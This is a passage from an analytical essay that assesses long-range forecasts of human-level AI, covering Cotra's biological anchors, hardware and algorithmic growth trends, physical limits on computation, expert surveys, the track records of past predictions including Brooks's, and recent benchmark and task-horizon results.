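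Yudkowsky also cites the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI forecasts always put the goal 30 years away. Open Philanthropy's 2020 report, with a median near 2050, fits the pattern. This is a reason for suspicion, but as Yudkowsky has his imaginary Open Philanthropy researchers point out, a sound method could also happen to give 30 years. They also point out an inconsistency in his argument. If their estimate contains no information, he can't know that its date is too late. He accepts part of the point and separates his two claims, that the estimate provides very little information and that he has other reasons to expect AGI sooner.

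### Cotra's biological anchors

In the 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra tried to fill the gap in Moravec's method by estimating the computation needed for training. She used six biological comparisons, which she called anchors.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP to train with 2020 methods |
|---|---|
| Brain activity during one human childhood | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting minutes | 10<sup>30</sup> |
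| The same, with tasks lasting hours | 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Amount of information in the human genome | 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting years | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| All animal brain activity during evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> |

At 2020 prices, 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion, far more than the world economy produces in a year. Cotra weighted the six estimates and asked when falling prices, better algorithms and larger budgets would make the required computation affordable. Under her model, the chance of transformative AI was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

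Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reviewed which inputs had been wrong. He used John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's data with the growth rates expected by Cotra and Davidson, who later extended her model. In the table, the expected growth in training computation is calculated from the other two expected figures.

| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch AI's figures |
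|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

At the expected rate, a thousandfold increase takes more than five years, while at Epoch's rate it takes less than three. About three quarters of the difference, counted in doublings, comes from algorithms. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that in 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative system that doesn't exist.

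That adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it caused the smaller part of the error. Keeping the 16 months would have given 1.7-fold growth a year, still far below 3.0. According to Alexander, later researchers found that algorithms can improve ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and AlexNet's task had become easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than any other main part of the model. She also treated several growth rates as fixed numbers, and the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that ranges would have shown how uncertain the result was. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

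With Epoch's figures, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander concludes that the method was largely sound and that one bad input made its answer wrong. The evidence supports only part of this conclusion, because the threshold, unlike the growth rates, can't be checked against data until human-level AI exists. The 2030 date agrees with much current opinion, but that doesn't show it is right. One reader of his post suspected that if Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander found this less convincing after looking into it, because she had so little research on algorithms to choose from.

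Yudkowsky had made a deeper objection to using a single rate of algorithmic progress. If the computation required halves every two to three years, researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power. They could not, because in 2006 nobody knew how to train networks with many layers, and extra computing power didn't help much. A faster rate raises the factor of 50 but doesn't fix this problem.

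Alexander replies that no comparable break has occurred since 2020, and that measuring progress in computation and efficiency has worked well. He is right so far. Yudkowsky had suspected that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, and AI has gone much further, although developers have also changed how they train it. But the earlier break came less than 20 years ago, and six years without another is a short test of a method that people use to forecast 30 years ahead, let alone 80 or 300.

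### A hardware date that looks too late

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, applied the recipe to the size of AI models. They measured ability by X, the number of failures before a system finds the right answer. In their tests, the chance of X failures falls roughly in proportion to X<sup>−α</sup>. If α is 2 or less, the average number of failures is infinite in the mathematical idealisation. Between 2 and 3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so a system usually succeeds but sometimes fails a huge number of times. Above 3, both are finite. Zhan and colleagues call this the Autonomous Level, at which a system could work without supervision.

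The researchers tested language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that α rose with size, and extrapolated the trend to α = 3. To get dates, they assumed that developers could train trillion-parameter models in 2025 and that the feasible size would double every 18 months.

| Task | Parameters needed | Wait from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law and coding | 10<sup>18</sup> | about 30 years |
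| Answering factual questions, writing patents and academic papers | 10<sup>21</sup> | about 40 years |
| General text from the internet | 10<sup>26</sup> | 70 years |

The middle figure should be 45 years on their assumptions. The last one gives 2095, close to a forecast of 80 years.

The result depends on what counts as a failure. Zhan and colleagues showed a model a question and the beginning of a human answer, then counted how many words it ranked above the one the person wrote next. They did not check solutions the model wrote itself. A model that preferred "so" and "thus" where the person wrote "hence" would be counted as failing twice, even if its own proof would have been perfect. The researchers describe this count as an upper bound on real failures. They assume the two rise in proportion, but say they have not yet verified this.

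Their results on school mathematics also suggest a problem with the test. The models did worse on simple word problems than on competition problems, and the researchers concluded that they could "hardly perform basic addition and subtraction". But the human answer to each word problem was only a number, so the test gave no credit for writing out the steps. When the largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, wrote out its steps, it solved more than 90% of problems from one of the same collections, according to its developers.

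In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The 30-year figure was therefore a poor guide to when AI could solve hard math problems. But a high score doesn't establish the reliability that Zhan and colleagues were asking about. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents can do four-to-eight-hour research tasks, but people had to step in during more than half of the ones they completed successfully.

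The extrapolation could also be too optimistic, because the largest models already fell below the straight line on most tasks, and Zhan and colleagues assumed that better training would bring them back to it. They also assumed that model size must grow at the pace of hardware, but in recent years developers have expanded training much faster than that by spending more money.

### Four different trends

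People often use "Moore's law" for several kinds of growth. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years. Bostrom noted that others had applied the law to speed, and he proposed redefining it as growth in computing power per dollar. AI forecasts also depend on how much computation developers buy and how well their algorithms use it.

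| Trend | Approximate recent growth |
|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of chip area | twofold every two years or more |
| Computation per dollar | 1.35-fold a year |
| Computation in the largest training runs | fivefold a year |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | threefold a year |

The second figure is the rate Xu and Shulman used in their objection to Hanson. The third is from Epoch AI, and Crox's 3.6-fold is lower partly because it includes plans for the next few years. The fourth is the least certain. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to growth of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

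Cheaper computation accounts for less than a fifth of the growth in training computation, again counted in doublings. Nearly all the rest comes from larger budgets and longer training runs. If chips stopped getting cheaper, training computation could still grow 3.7-fold a year for as long as budgets kept rising, so a slowdown in Moore's law need not slow AI immediately. Engineers can also get more computation out of each transistor. Processors largely stopped gaining clock speed around 2005, and chipmakers turned to running many operations in parallel, which suits neural networks.

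In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec explains that the computers AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions per second for decades. Computing became far cheaper, but funding shrank just as fast. Researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. A forecaster who looked only at the price of computing would have expected steady progress throughout.

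### When the growth runs out

Rapid growth in spending can't last. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost rises 3.7-fold a year, it passes $1 trillion in just over five years and the world's annual output within nine. Shortages of power or chips could end the growth sooner. Once budgets stop outgrowing the economy, progress depends on cheaper chips and better algorithms, so Moore's law matters much more than it does now.

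Suppose human-level AI needs a million times as much effective computation as today's systems use. This invented figure illustrates how much growth would have to slow for the wait to be very long.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years for a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the rates in Crox's comparison | 10.7-fold | 6 |
| Chips and algorithms, with fixed budgets | 4-fold | 10 |
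| Chips alone | 1.35-fold | 46 |
| Budgets alone, in line with economic growth of 3.5% a year | 1.035-fold | about 400 |

Growth would have to fall to 19% a year for a wait of 80 years, and to just under 5% for a wait of 300. If chips kept improving at their recent pace, the wait would be shorter than 80 years even if algorithms stopped improving and budgets stopped growing. A 300-year wait would require flat budgets and almost no improvement in chips or algorithms. That could happen, especially if Hanson is right that better algorithms depend on better hardware, because the two would then slow down together.

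Current types of chips may have only a few decades of improvement left. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the energy efficiency of these chips could rise about 200-fold before reaching a physical limit. That is fewer than eight doublings, which would take less than 20 years if efficiency doubled as quickly as the price of computing has halved. Going further would require another technology. Computing has changed technologies before, from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors, but we can't predict the date of the next change from past trends.

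The ultimate limits are much further away. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second, if it turned all its mass into energy for computing. He estimated that Moore's law would take about 250 years to get there. A current AI chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup>. If that doubled every 18 months, it would reach about 10<sup>31</sup> after 80 years and Lloyd's maximum after about 180. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded from the total energy a civilisation could ever collect in an expanding universe that Moore's law could not continue for more than about 600 years.

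The hardware growth behind such a forecast must therefore stop eventually, and at the traditional pace a single machine would reach its limits in well under 300 years. Human-level AI may not need to come close to these limits, since brains don't.

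## How have long-range predictions about AI turned out?

It will be 274 years before anyone can check a forecast for 2300. Its nearer implications are easier to check, as are older forecasts whose dates have passed, but both kinds of evidence are biased. Human-level AI has not arrived by most definitions, so every expired prediction of it was too early. Forecasts whose dates are still in the future can so far only be shown to be too late. If someone in 2016 expected machines to do something by 2050 and they did it in 2025, we already know the forecast was 25 years too late, but if they do it in 2075, nobody will know the size of the error for another half-century.

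### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 statements about the future of AI that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year by which the predictor thought AI was 50% likely if one was given, and the median expert's answer if the source was a survey. Some predictors gave a date only for partial AI or only for superhuman AI. He used those dates without adjustment because the two kinds were about equally common.

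The predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by 50 years, though only seven of the 95 fell after 2100. The predicted waits varied less, with 34 of the 95 predictors expecting human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they made their predictions. That range is convenient for predictors because it makes current research look important and carries little risk of embarrassment during their careers.

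The evidence also counts against the Maes-Garreau law, a popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly named the law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the expected death.

By 2012, the predicted dates had passed for 15 of the 95 predictions. The time between making a prediction and the date it gave followed much the same pattern in these 15 as in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the newer predictions shared the faults of the old ones. That seems likely, but a habitual answer, such as Platt's 30 years, can still turn out to be right.

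Published predictions also overrepresent enthusiasts. When the computer scientist Donald Michie polled dozens of colleagues in the early 1970s, their answers suggested that most did not expect human-level AI before 2014. They were right, but the whole poll is only one of the 95 predictions.

The study's most quoted result, that experts' predictions look like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Five people, including Brooks, appeared in both the supposed expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by each predictor's actual field. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say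 anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results.

| Predictor | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The people who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest. The cluster remains after the correction, but it is much weaker among other AI researchers, nearly a quarter of whom predicted a wait of more than 75 years. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and a few more predictions could change these percentages a lot.

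Armstrong and Sotala give a better reason to distrust experts on this question. People develop good judgement when they face similar problems repeatedly and get quick feedback. Researchers predicting when human-level AI will arrive have never seen it happen and may never learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can often predict how long hard work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. If Brooks is right that AI still needs a new idea, its equivalent of the rocket, then his late date is as uncertain as anyone's early one.

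### Four surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach people who would never publish a predicted date. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received replies from 2,052 people, of whom 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake. The table shows when the combined answers reached a 50% chance.

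| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Over eight years, the predicted wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Almost all of the change came after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts put the drop between 2022 and 2023 at one to five decades, depending on the question.

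The survey's questions barely changed between rounds, but the group surveyed did. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two rounds went to authors from two machine learning conferences, and later rounds covered six venues. AI Impacts also warns against adding a 2019 survey by other researchers to the series, because those researchers had reworded the definitions. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest round because those companies now publish less.

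All three revisions of the every-task date moved it earlier. Forecasters who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds, because they would already have made any change they could predict. A run in one direction suggests that researchers had been reacting too slowly. But there were only three revisions, and the first moved the date by only two years. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

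An older survey makes the trend look less steady. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was between 2040 and 2050. Their target was easier than doing every task better than anyone, but the latest survey gives nearly the same year after more than a decade of substantial progress.

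### Every task and every occupation

The gap between the last two columns of the survey table is the strangest part of the series. The same survey can give a wait of 18 years or 74, and the longer wait is close to the 80-year forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date to a need for "not just capability but also economic deployment". But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. It also told them to ignore any advantage workers have just from being human, so the idea that they reserved some jobs for people doesn't explain the gap well either.

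The order of the questions probably matters. Before respondents estimated when every occupation would be automated, they considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named one that they thought machines would take over last. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they would find a late date natural. Similarly, people in the experiments on causes of death gave more weight to possibilities that someone had spelled out. Most survey respondents answered only one of the two questions, so few individuals contradicted themselves.

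AI Impacts also varied the form of the question, as its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes. It asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a fixed year. In 2016, the fixed-year question led to later predicted dates.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the 2023 gap hard to believe for another reason. Machines would be able to do everything, including AI research, better and more cheaply than people, yet some occupation would remain beyond them for two more generations. He suspected that respondents had assumed a normal world and not thought further. That criticism is fair, but we can't tell from it which date to keep. Respondents may have put the date for occupations too late because they neglected the effects of automated research, or the date for "every task" too early because they didn't picture the hardest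 ones.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions and reporting a range. For the 2023 data, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That leaves a 40% chance that full automation does not arrive within this 55-year range.

### Milestones with dates

The surveys also asked when AI would reach smaller milestones, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the 2016 answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The table gives the median predicted date for six of the 32 milestones.

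| Milestone | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Programs beat leading professionals in 2017 (two players) and 2019 (six players) |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft, a war game | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019, but not above the very best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2022 | Robots folded laundry in demonstrations from 2024, more slowly than people |
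| Write short, simple Python programs | 2024 | Language models could do this by 2021 |
| Write a school essay that would earn a high grade | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90 |

The respondents did well on short waits, with errors of only a few years. Their one large error in the table was on the most distant date, when they expected the mathematics to take 34 years and it took about nine. DeepSeek's model could make many attempts and check its own work, which students in an exam hall can't. Laundry is the only task that has clearly taken longer than they expected. These six tasks are a small selection, but they fit the contrast between language and robotic grasping in Hanson's survey.

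According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and write a song that passes for a popular musician's new release. Current coding agents seem able to meet the two programming goals, although people could disagree about what counts as "from scratch" and "without help". In 2025 the streaming company Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos played two AI-generated tracks and one human one to 9,000 people, and 97% could not tell which was which. This doesn't quite meet the song goal, because experienced listeners comparing a fake with one musician's real songs would be harder to fool.

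### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters with money at stake have made larger errors over shorter periods. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected the best AI to solve 12.7% by mid-2022 and just over half by mid-2025. A Google model solved 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had expected.

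In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with superforecasters and subject experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

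The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel seems to have the same problem. The institute questions the panel every month, which supplies some of the feedback that forecasters of human-level AI normally lack. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert predicted a score of 14%, and AI reached 33%. The institute concluded that its median expert was underestimating progress. The comparison is imperfect because the 33% came from an older set of problems.

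These misses are a reason to doubt a late date that rests on slow progress in mathematics or programming. They are weaker evidence about human-level AI as a whole. Benchmark problems have checkable answers, so developers can train and test their systems on them thousands of times, but most jobs don't consist of such problems. In the 2022 tournament, the same participants were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, so they didn't generally underestimate technology.

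### Forecasts that were too fast

The founders of AI made the best-known errors in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. They proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, where they expected ten people to make significant progress on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but more than 60 years later they still can't.

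Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, analyse the Dartmouth proposal and one of its first critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1965 Dreyfus argued that early successes on simple problems would not carry over to harder ones. He predicted the following decades far more accurately than Simon, who knew much more about computers. The founders had a reasonable case because their programs had improved fast, but they had no experience of how progress slows in a new field.

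Alan Turing was more cautious than Simon. In 1950 he predicted that in about 50 years a computer could convince 30% of questioners, after five minutes of typed conversation, that it was human. A chatbot reached 33% at an event in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old boy with poor English. In a more careful experiment published by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2024, GPT-4 convinced 54%. Turing's 50-year forecast was too early by 14 or 24 years, depending on which test one accepts.

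Car and technology executives repeated the founders' error in their predictions about driverless cars, with much more money involved. Brooks has kept a list of 20 such predictions made up to 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that none of those has come true, even late. Brooks marks strictly and doesn't count a car as driverless if it can get help from a remote person. A more generous marker would accept today's robot taxis as partial successes, several years late.

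Recent short-range forecasts have slipped too. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described superhuman AI arriving in late 2027. In early 2026 the project graded the scenario's account of 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events predicted for late 2027 would happen around spring 2029. Later in 2026, the project moved its forecasts earlier again.

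The Metaculus forecast for AGI also moved later, from 2031 to 2033, so the expected wait grew from six years to seven. It would have shrunk to five if the date had stayed the same. Nothing has yet proved either date wrong, but anyone who had extended the forecast's steep fall since 2020 would have expected AGI almost immediately, and the forecast moved later instead.

### Brooks's own record

Brooks, who gave a date centuries away, has also published forecasts that people can check. On 1 January 2018 he listed dated predictions about cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year, but for many he predicted only that they would happen no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050.

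In January 2026 Brooks judged that his list of predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been "a little too optimistic". He had predicted that no laboratory would have a robot that could carry parcels from a van into a house before 2025, and he had still seen nothing like it. He had also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published. Language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea what it would be.

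Brooks also thought that by 2025 people would be using a conversational program that keeps long-term context and doesn't repeat itself. He says that language models avoid repeating themselves but don't keep long-term context, because they have no memory that updates beyond the current conversation. Some products do save notes between conversations, and he gives them little credit for it, but this is far from the continuous learning he had in mind.

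Brooks words his predictions in a way that makes a good score easier. If he says something will come no earlier than 2028, he is wrong only if it comes sooner, and right even if it never comes. He acknowledges this. He now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his mid-2026 revision, he expects to record them as "not wrong". In the same revision, he declared seven predictions settled before their dates and left 19 open.

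One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large American cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's sister company, served five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. To be fair to his opponents, Brooks relaxed the definition of driverless to include cars that get help from remote operators. But he had also predicted that no major city would have a driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he was saying that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this". Under the relaxed definition, that prediction was too pessimistic by about eight years.

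On the whole, Brooks did far better than the executives. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he explains this by saying that people confuse the pace of research with the pace of use. He thinks a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, wide use takes another 20 or more, and changing the economy takes over 50. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. He rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012, and by August 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

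This explains the executives' mistake well, but it also limits what we can infer from his record about superhuman AI. The first superhuman system needs only the research stage, where Brooks allows for surprises. His list includes some steps on the way to human-level AI, such as a system with the continuous existence of a mouse (no earlier than 2030), a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog (no earlier than 2048), and one that understands people as a six-year-old does (not in his lifetime). None of these dates has arrived. His successful predictions about taxis, parcels and rockets therefore barely test the belief that led him to 2300.

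### Long-range forecasts in other fields

There is surprisingly little evidence on how long-range forecasts in other fields have turned out. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for it when writing *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that very few old forecasts were precise enough to score. Most gave no probabilities.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 political experts over two decades. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by five years out. Tetlock and three colleagues later scored some longer forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years, on subjects deliberately chosen because they change slowly. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would obtain nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national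 borders. So some long-range knowledge is possible, but how much depends heavily on the subject.

Population is the classic example of a successful long-range forecast. In the late 1950s the United Nations projected that 6.28 billion people would be alive in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, an error of 3% after four decades. Demographers know how many people are already alive and roughly how fast birth and death rates change. AI forecasters have no comparable information, except perhaps about computing power.

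Long-range forecasts about technology have had mixed results. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. When Richard Albright had a panel score the list in 2002, the panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found a similar divide in forecasts of military technology made 20 to 30 years ahead, which were much more accurate about information than about physical effects. Similarly, robots lagged behind software on the milestones above.

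In 1999 Kurzweil made predictions for both 2009 and 2019, so his accuracy can be compared over two time spans. Armstrong asked volunteers to mark the predictions, and they judged about 42% true or mostly true for 2009 but only about 24% for 2019. Kurzweil's success rate was roughly half as high for the later date, though he worked from the same trends. Most of the failed 2019 predictions were of things that had not happened yet.

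### How wide the range should be

The Putnam milestone took 0.3 times as long as forecasters expected, Turing's test took up to 1.5 times as long, and Simon's chess champion took four times as long. These ratios give a rough idea of the errors in long-range forecasts. If a forecast of 80 years could be wrong by the same factors, superhuman AI might arrive anywhere from about 22 to 320 years from now. That range includes both 80 and 300 years, as well as the Forecasting Research Institute panel's date of 2050, but not the forecasts for the next few years.

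This range is only illustrative. People remember Simon's predictions because they failed so badly, which makes typical errors look larger than they are. But the range leaves out his forecast that machines would do all human work, which still hasn't come true, so its error is still growing. The dates within the range are also not equally likely, because a forecaster in 2026 can see which milestones AI has reached since Simon made his predictions.

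Correcting a new forecast for past errors makes sense only when it resembles the forecasts that failed, in subject as well as method. Multiplying each wait by four, as Simon's error might suggest, would have meant expecting machines to match the best Putnam entrants in about 2150. Cutting each wait to a third, based on the benchmark forecasts, would have moved the executives' dates for driverless cars even closer, when they were already too early. Forecast dates have lately been too late for software and too early for robots, so it isn't obvious which way to move a date for AI that must do the work of both.

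## Which of the obstacles have been overcome, and which remain?

Since Brooks began using the year 2300 in his talks, AI has overcome some of the obstacles that long forecasts relied on but made little progress on others. Brooks hasn't changed his mind, and a late 2025 profile in the Deccan Herald reported that he plans to write a book about the nature of intelligence and why people won't create it artificially for another 300 years.

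### Mathematics and abstract reasoning

Several of Hanson's respondents thought that machines were centuries away from human-level abstract thinking. Mathematics is the most measurable part of it. Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection, consists of research-level problems with definite answers. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), an update in June addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answer keys may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain most of a rise this large.

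Research problems, unlike test problems, don't have known answers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists several results from 2026 that go beyond tests. OpenAI used AI to construct a proof about how solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a force acts on the fluid. It also published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by a model, many with proofs a computer can check. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

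ARC-AGI-3 tests another kind of reasoning by placing the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, where the player must work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best AI scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Astra achieved the September score on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what stays in the model's context. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, but both are far above any AI's score in the spring.

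Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, thinks a harder obstacle lies behind these results. Current models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, and he argues that they may be unable to form new ones from raw experience. In the report's thought experiment, a modern model is trained only on science from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. But no single person got from that science to general relativity either, and it took many scientists more than two centuries. Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AI systems might overcome the obstacle even if each system stayed near human level, but nobody has a test that would settle the question.

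### Long tasks done without help

Brooks told Ford that no AI system had any grasp of long-term goals. METR measures something close to this with its time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that an AI completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A set of tasks can't show how much further a model could go if the model can already do nearly all of them.

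Longer tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

In November 2026, METR extended its collection of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year about 20 months later. However, the human times for the new long tasks are estimates.

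A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, found the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizable share of developers' computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

Progress has been much weaker on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work at Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, met the organisation's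 standard for employees.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how many of the company's own research tasks were completed by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These estimates are self-reported, and researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If the mix stayed the same, agents did better on the longer tasks in October (35%) than on tasks half as long in March (23%), so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate would have more than doubled in seven months.

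OpenAI reports a success rate near 50% on tasks of two to four hours, which looks far below METR's figure of a working week. Much of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR's figures are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. At ten times the speed, a specialist would finish a 40-hour task in about four hours, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

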